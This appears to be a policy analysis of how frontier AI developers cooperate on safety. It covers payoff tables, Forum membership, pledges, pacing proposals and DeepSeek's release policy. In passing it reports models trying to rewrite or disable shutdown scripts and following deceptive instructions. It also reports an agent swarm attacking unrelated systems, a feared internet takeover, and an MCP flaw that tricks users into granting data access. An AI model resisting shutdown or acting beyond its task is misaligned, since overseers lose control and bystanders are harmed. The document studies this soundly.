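Companies share connectors because a connector is worth little to a company that doesn't share it. The table shows how much this matters in the two-firm market from the first section, where each firm has a unit cost of $30 and initially earns $900. It lists firm A's profit from three kinds of cooperation with firm B.

| Kind of cooperation | A takes part | A does not |
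|---|---|---|
| Both adopt a connector that makes each product worth $9 more to customers | $1,089 | $900 |
| A shares a discovery that makes a product worth $9 more | $1,089 | $1,296 |
| A joins B in a limit on capability that makes a product worth $9 less | $729 | $1,089 |

A does better by keeping the discovery to itself, but a connector that B did not support would bring it nothing.

Some safety findings resemble connectors. Nalley describes a weakness in MCP that lets attackers trick users into granting access to their data, because programs can connect without registering with each other first. Every company that uses MCP has this problem, and none can fix the standard alone. Safety methods that make one developer's model more attractive are closer to the discovery in the second row. A would gain by sharing such a method only if its wider use raised the value of both products by at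 least another $9, for example by preventing accidents that make customers distrust AI in general.

A limit on capability gives A the opposite incentive. If B accepts the limit, A earns $360 more by refusing it. A would accept only if its own restraint reduced its expected losses from accidents by more than $360, or if B would retaliate. An open-source foundation cannot give A a reason to accept. It also lets members leave whenever they like. Departures are harmless when members share software, because those who stay can keep using all of it, but they do much more damage to a pacing agreement.

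## Which frontier AI developers join, and which stay out

Only Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part in all four main cooperative efforts on AI safety outside China. One is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members share safety information. The other three are written promises: the commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9, 2026. The table also shows the overall safety grades that the Future of Life Institute gave nine of the developers in July 2026.

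| Developer | Forum member, March 2025 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House, September 2026 | Paris, November 2026 | Safety grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | C |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | D+ |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | – |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No | – |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | No | Yes | Yes | No | F |
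| Mistral | No | Yes | No | Yes | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | No | Yes | No | No | D− |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | No | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No | F |
| Moonshot | No | No | No | No | – |

In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish by February 2025 frameworks for managing severe risks. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep such risks below limits they had set. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese company among them. Neither Z.ai nor Mistral had published a framework by June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence.

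In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, also signed safety commitments from a Chinese industry association. They promised to test their models for dangers, to be open about what the models could do, and to make particular staff responsible for safety. These commitments overlap with the Seoul commitments, so a Chinese developer marked "No" in the table may still have made similar promises.

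### How a developer gets into the Forum

For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A developer can therefore qualify while trailing the leaders by almost a year. By the estimates in an earlier section, the best open-weight models are three to ten months behind, so Moonshot would probably qualify.

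The other criteria are harder to meet. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, as it stood in September 2024, requires a developer to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and to publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. The developer must show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and that it supports safety research, including evaluations by outsiders. It must also take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years.

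SpaceXAI might fail the safety reviews. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had published danger thresholds but had no procedure connecting them to release decisions. DeepSeek published no guidelines until December 2026.

Member fees fund the Forum, and the three-year minimum discourages a developer from joining briefly to improve its reputation or read a few confidential reports. The fees are unlikely to matter much to companies that spend billions of dollars on computing. Having to tell competitors about flaws in their own models is a greater deterrent for them.

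### Two promises with different signers

Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

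The Accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

The Paris Call covers similar issues but includes governments (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Developers promise to disclose known risks, support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and build ways to shut down models under their control. Governments and companies also promise to share warnings about serious incidents. The declaration sets no common limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, said it was too weak (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

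The Paris Call is open to new signers. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out one company, Japan's Sakana AI.

Stability tests tell us little about unenforced agreements like these. Large alliances in the six-firm example broke up because members had to do extra research, but a company that signs an unenforced promise can carry on as it would have anyway, so any number of companies can sign. A missing signature is also hard to interpret. Microsoft and Amazon may have declined to sign the Accord, or the White House may not have invited them.

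### Signing and contributing

Companies that signed more of the three promises tended to receive better grades, with exceptions. Mistral and SpaceXAI each signed two and received an F, while Alibaba signed none and received a D−. The grades predate the Accord and the Paris Call, so they cannot show whether those promises changed companies' behavior, only that a company with a poor safety record may sign.

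Some companies have taken steps more demanding than signing an agreement. After Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, Anthropic committed to do this without waiting for its rivals, and it had begun by November. OpenAI published figures on how quickly its models were improving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

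OpenAI and Anthropic also report slowing down training. Liu (2026) writes in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report on DeepSeek's new risk policy, that OpenAI said on November 18 it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. Altman said that slowing down had been a real competitive disadvantage.

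These are the companies' own accounts, and AI developers also delay models for technical reasons. But if the delays were for safety, the two companies did more than they had previously offered. No major developer had committed to pause first, and in July the Future of Life Institute noted that each supported a pause only if rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on identical terms that others could verify.

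### Amodei's three steps and his rivals' replies

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with its task. He worried that within 6–12 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet. Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

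1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access to its models, its training methods and its staff's work.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

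The first step would make the second easier to enforce, because evaluators inside each company could notice cheating sooner.

The second step would leave out Chinese developers, even though a single close competitor outside a pacing agreement can undermine it. Amodei proposes to hold them back by restricting their access to advanced chips and making American models harder for them to copy. As Gan's model suggests, this could give the leader longer to pause safely, but a joint pause would be safer still. Amodei told CBS News that China's refusal to slow down would be the "toughest dilemma" in his plan.

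Elon Musk replied within hours that "Dario is right". Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation. Both executives supported the general idea without accepting a particular limit.

The laws that Amodei called for in November would also require embedded evaluators, so the first step would no longer be voluntary.

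In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Amodei's "Race to the Top" because it encourages rivals to move faster as well as to copy Anthropic's safety practices. Mowshowitz thinks even those practices are far from adequate, so the gain in safety may not be worth the added speed.

### OpenAI's measure and Anthropic's answer

A pacing agreement needs some way to measure progress. Pachocki proposed measuring how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. If *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, its *loss* is the average of −ln *p*, and its *perplexity* is *e* raised to the loss. If *p* is always one in ten, the loss is about 2.30 and the perplexity is 10. If *p* rises to one in eight, they fall to about 2.08 and 8.

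Companies would adopt common limits based on this and other measures. Each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models reached a set milestone. Because each company would promise individually, the plan might carry less antitrust risk than a contract to slow down, though a court could still treat the promises as an agreement.

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, broadened this idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how far it surpasses people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI developers to agree on the limits and to require safeguards before each step up. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal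 a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The criticism has some force, because a limit that rises whenever companies judge their own safeguards sufficient may never stop anyone. The limit would be more meaningful if independent judges assessed the safeguards.

Anthropic answered four days later with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which it published its own loss figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued that loss is a flawed limit because it misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could easily game it, and it would push them towards *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward.

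A company that had reached the limit could move its spending from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Its models would keep improving at tasks such as programming while their loss stayed the same. If every member did this, the agreement would change how they competed without slowing them much. A workable agreement would therefore need several measures, and outside evaluators to check them.

By December 4 the two companies had exchanged information but had not agreed on a limit. The exchange still matters because each now knows more about how fast the other is moving, and a company is more likely to hold back if it can see its rival doing the same.

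### The Chinese response

At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, several of China's senior AI experts rejected calls for a slowdown. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs a national laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI (Kanchwala, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*). Gao would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads an institute on AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces, not powerful figures with vested interests, should set the pace. Gong also called for mandatory incident reporting.

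These speakers were advisers and academics, so DeepSeek or Moonshot might respond differently if offered an agreement. The speakers also did not reject every restriction. Gao made an exception for systems that rewrite their own goals, which covers part of what worries Amodei.

Other Chinese critics question the Americans' motives. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes an analyst who describes the slowdown as an attempt by the leaders to turn a short-term advantage into lasting barriers for others. The article notes that Amodei's essay appeared a day after news of Anthropic's plans to go public, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI were still expanding. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports another expert's prediction that no company would slow down, because each wants the others to slow while it keeps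 going.

A joint slowdown would help the leading companies, as critics say, because the ranking stays the same if every company advances at the same reduced speed. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader is also more willing to pause. We should therefore expect leaders to propose a slowdown and followers to be suspicious, whether or not the leaders are sincere.

Self-interest does not fully explain the plan, because American companies would lose some of their lead if they slowed down and Chinese companies did not. The charge of self-interest applies better to chip controls and costly testing rules, which could hold back competitors more than the leaders. It would be much weaker if the leaders accepted limits that reduced their own sales.

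China and the United States have made more progress on warning each other. In September they announced a dialogue and an incident hotline, which the experts in Hong Kong supported. The hotline's status is unclear, though, and their economic negotiators do not appear to have followed up on it at a regional summit in Shenzhen in November. Gong said the two sides still had to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents they must report.

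An incident hotline requires much less of China than a pacing agreement, because each country can still develop AI as fast as it likes. A warning can also protect both the sender and the recipient. The main risk is that a report reveals a weakness in the sender's systems.

### Developers that release their weights

Open-weight developers have different incentives, wherever they are based. A company that runs its model on its own servers can block a newly discovered jailbreak for every user. A developer cannot withdraw a model's weights after releasing them, as Amodei pointed out in a July post for Anthropic. It can fix the version it hosts, but not the copies others have downloaded. A private report about a jailbreak is therefore less useful to an open-weight developer, though it can help protect the next model.

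A model's behavior can depend heavily on safeguards that stay on the developer's servers. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the safety organization Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 12% of tests when DeepSeek's filters were active and in 40% when they were not. Someone who downloads the weights does not get those filters.

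Open-weight developers can give a model away and still earn money from related services. DeepSeek sells access to models on its own servers, and Alibaba rents out computing power. This income can make them risky partners for private research. Suppose three firms compete in the $120 market from earlier sections, each with a unit cost of $30 and a profit of $506. Firms A and B can make a discovery together that neither could make alone, and it would lower unit costs by $9:

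| | Profit of A | Profit of B before service income | Profit of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No joint research | $506 | $506 | $506 |
| A and B keep the discovery private | $729 | $729 | $324 |
| B publishes the discovery | $613 | $613 | $613 |

B will publish if publishing brings it more than $116 in extra service income. A's gain from the partnership then falls from $223 to $106, and C gets the discovery without joining. A could ask B to keep joint results secret, but secrecy would be hard to reconcile with releasing a model built on them.

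Open weights both help and hinder a pacing agreement. Anyone can test a released model, so its developer can no longer hide how capable it is. But nobody can undo a release, so the agreement has to apply before it happens. If closed developers slow down, free models become better substitutes for theirs, which gives open-weight developers a commercial reason to stay outside. They already have a large audience. Global Times reports that Chinese models account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, more than American models.

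Open-weight developers are still willing to sign promises. Mistral and Hugging Face signed the Paris Call, which acknowledges that people may remove a model's safeguards but says that efforts to address this should preserve the benefits of open-weight development. Amodei opposes a ban on open weights and wants safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

### DeepSeek's new policy

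On December 3, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy for managing severe risks. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek approves a model's hosted version and its weights separately. Before it releases any model openly, it tests the model without the safeguards that run on its servers.

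Liu explains how DeepSeek sorts models into three levels in each area:

| Level | How the new model compares | Condition for releasing its weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open-weight model | It passes the usual safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the frontier | Extra risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier of models available through controlled services | Committee approval, and evidence that the remaining risk is well below DeepSeek's danger limits |

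These levels are based on the idea that a model adds little danger if people can already download a stronger one. But this makes DeepSeek's standard depend on what its competitors release. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 on a test of hacking skill, the best closed model scores 60, and DeepSeek has built a model that scores 53. DeepSeek's model is at L2, so it needs the committee's approval. If Moonshot then releases an open-weight model that scores 54, DeepSeek's model falls to L1 and no longer needs approval. If every open-weight developer used the same rule, each release would make the next one easier.

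Like the American companies' pledges, this depends on what competitors do. That dependence could also keep DeepSeek under stricter checks for longer, if its open-weight competitors held back their strongest models. An agreement among open-weight developers on releases might therefore achieve more than any one company's policy.

The committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's managers and staff, and may invite outside experts when necessary. Liu notes that it is unclear whether companies will keep such promises when they conflict with profit. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that tests of DeepSeek's latest model in October found stronger safety controls than in earlier versions, but that the model could still disable shutdown software and follow deceptive instructions.

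### Three possible alliances

The models make different predictions for alliances that share safety research, share capability research or limit pace:

| | Safety research | Capability research | Limits on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely members | A few large contributors if the results are public; most trusted developers if members share private warnings | Developers of similar ability | The leaders, if they fear a disaster enough and can check on each other |
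| Likely to refuse | Developers that can use published results for free | Leaders whose partners would contribute too little | Followers that hope to catch up |
| Likely to be refused | Developers that members suspect of copying or leaking | Weak followers, close product rivals and open-weight developers | Nobody near the frontier |
| Situation in December 2026 | Six American companies in the Forum; no Chinese developer | No known pool among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Statements of support, but no agreed limit |

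The predictions fit safety research fairly well. The six Forum members share private warnings, while other developers can read what they publish. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the three best grades. The limit in the six-firm example is also three contributors, but this is probably a coincidence, because these developers differ in size and the grades cover much more than research.

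It is harder to explain why the leaders do not pool capability research. Their models score close together, so the theory of unequal partners does little to explain why they would refuse each other. Bloch's model predicts that all but a few firms in an industry will form an alliance, even when they compete fiercely in the product market. The closest real case is the access to OpenAI's technology that Microsoft got with its investment, but that looks more like a follower paying a leader than leaders pooling research.

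One reason may be that the firms in Bloch's model share what they already know and are sure of what they will get in return, whereas an AI company cannot easily judge a rival's secret method before seeing it and cannot give it back afterwards. Each leader may also hope to pull far ahead alone, especially if AI is speeding up AI research. Antitrust law is another risk, but it does not forbid all joint research, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

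Leaders proposed a slowdown and advisers in the country trying to catch up rejected it, which broadly matches the theory. But the models do not easily explain why OpenAI and Anthropic would slow down before reaching an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company gains from slowing down while its rival races only if the danger is very high. The companies may believe that it is, or they may care about more than profit. They may also want to show rivals and governments that they are serious, or they may be citing safety to explain delays that would have happened anyway.

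Google and Meta signed the White House Accord, whose terms include outside audits and board oversight, but not the Paris Call, whose terms are only slightly more demanding. Free-riding cannot explain this, since signing imposes almost no burden. They may have declined because the Paris Call supports standards set by national authorities and clearer legal responsibility when AI causes large-scale damage. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft accepted the same text, and the models do not account for companies' relations with governments.

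DeepSeek's policy is also surprising, because DeepSeek adopted it without joining any of the four groups in the first table. The policy refers to danger limits from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so Chinese institutions had some influence on it. DeepSeek may also have wanted to reassure customers or prepare for Chinese regulation. A developer can thus adopt some of the practices an alliance promotes without joining it. Models of membership leave out this possibility when they treat every outsider as doing only what is profitable for it alone.
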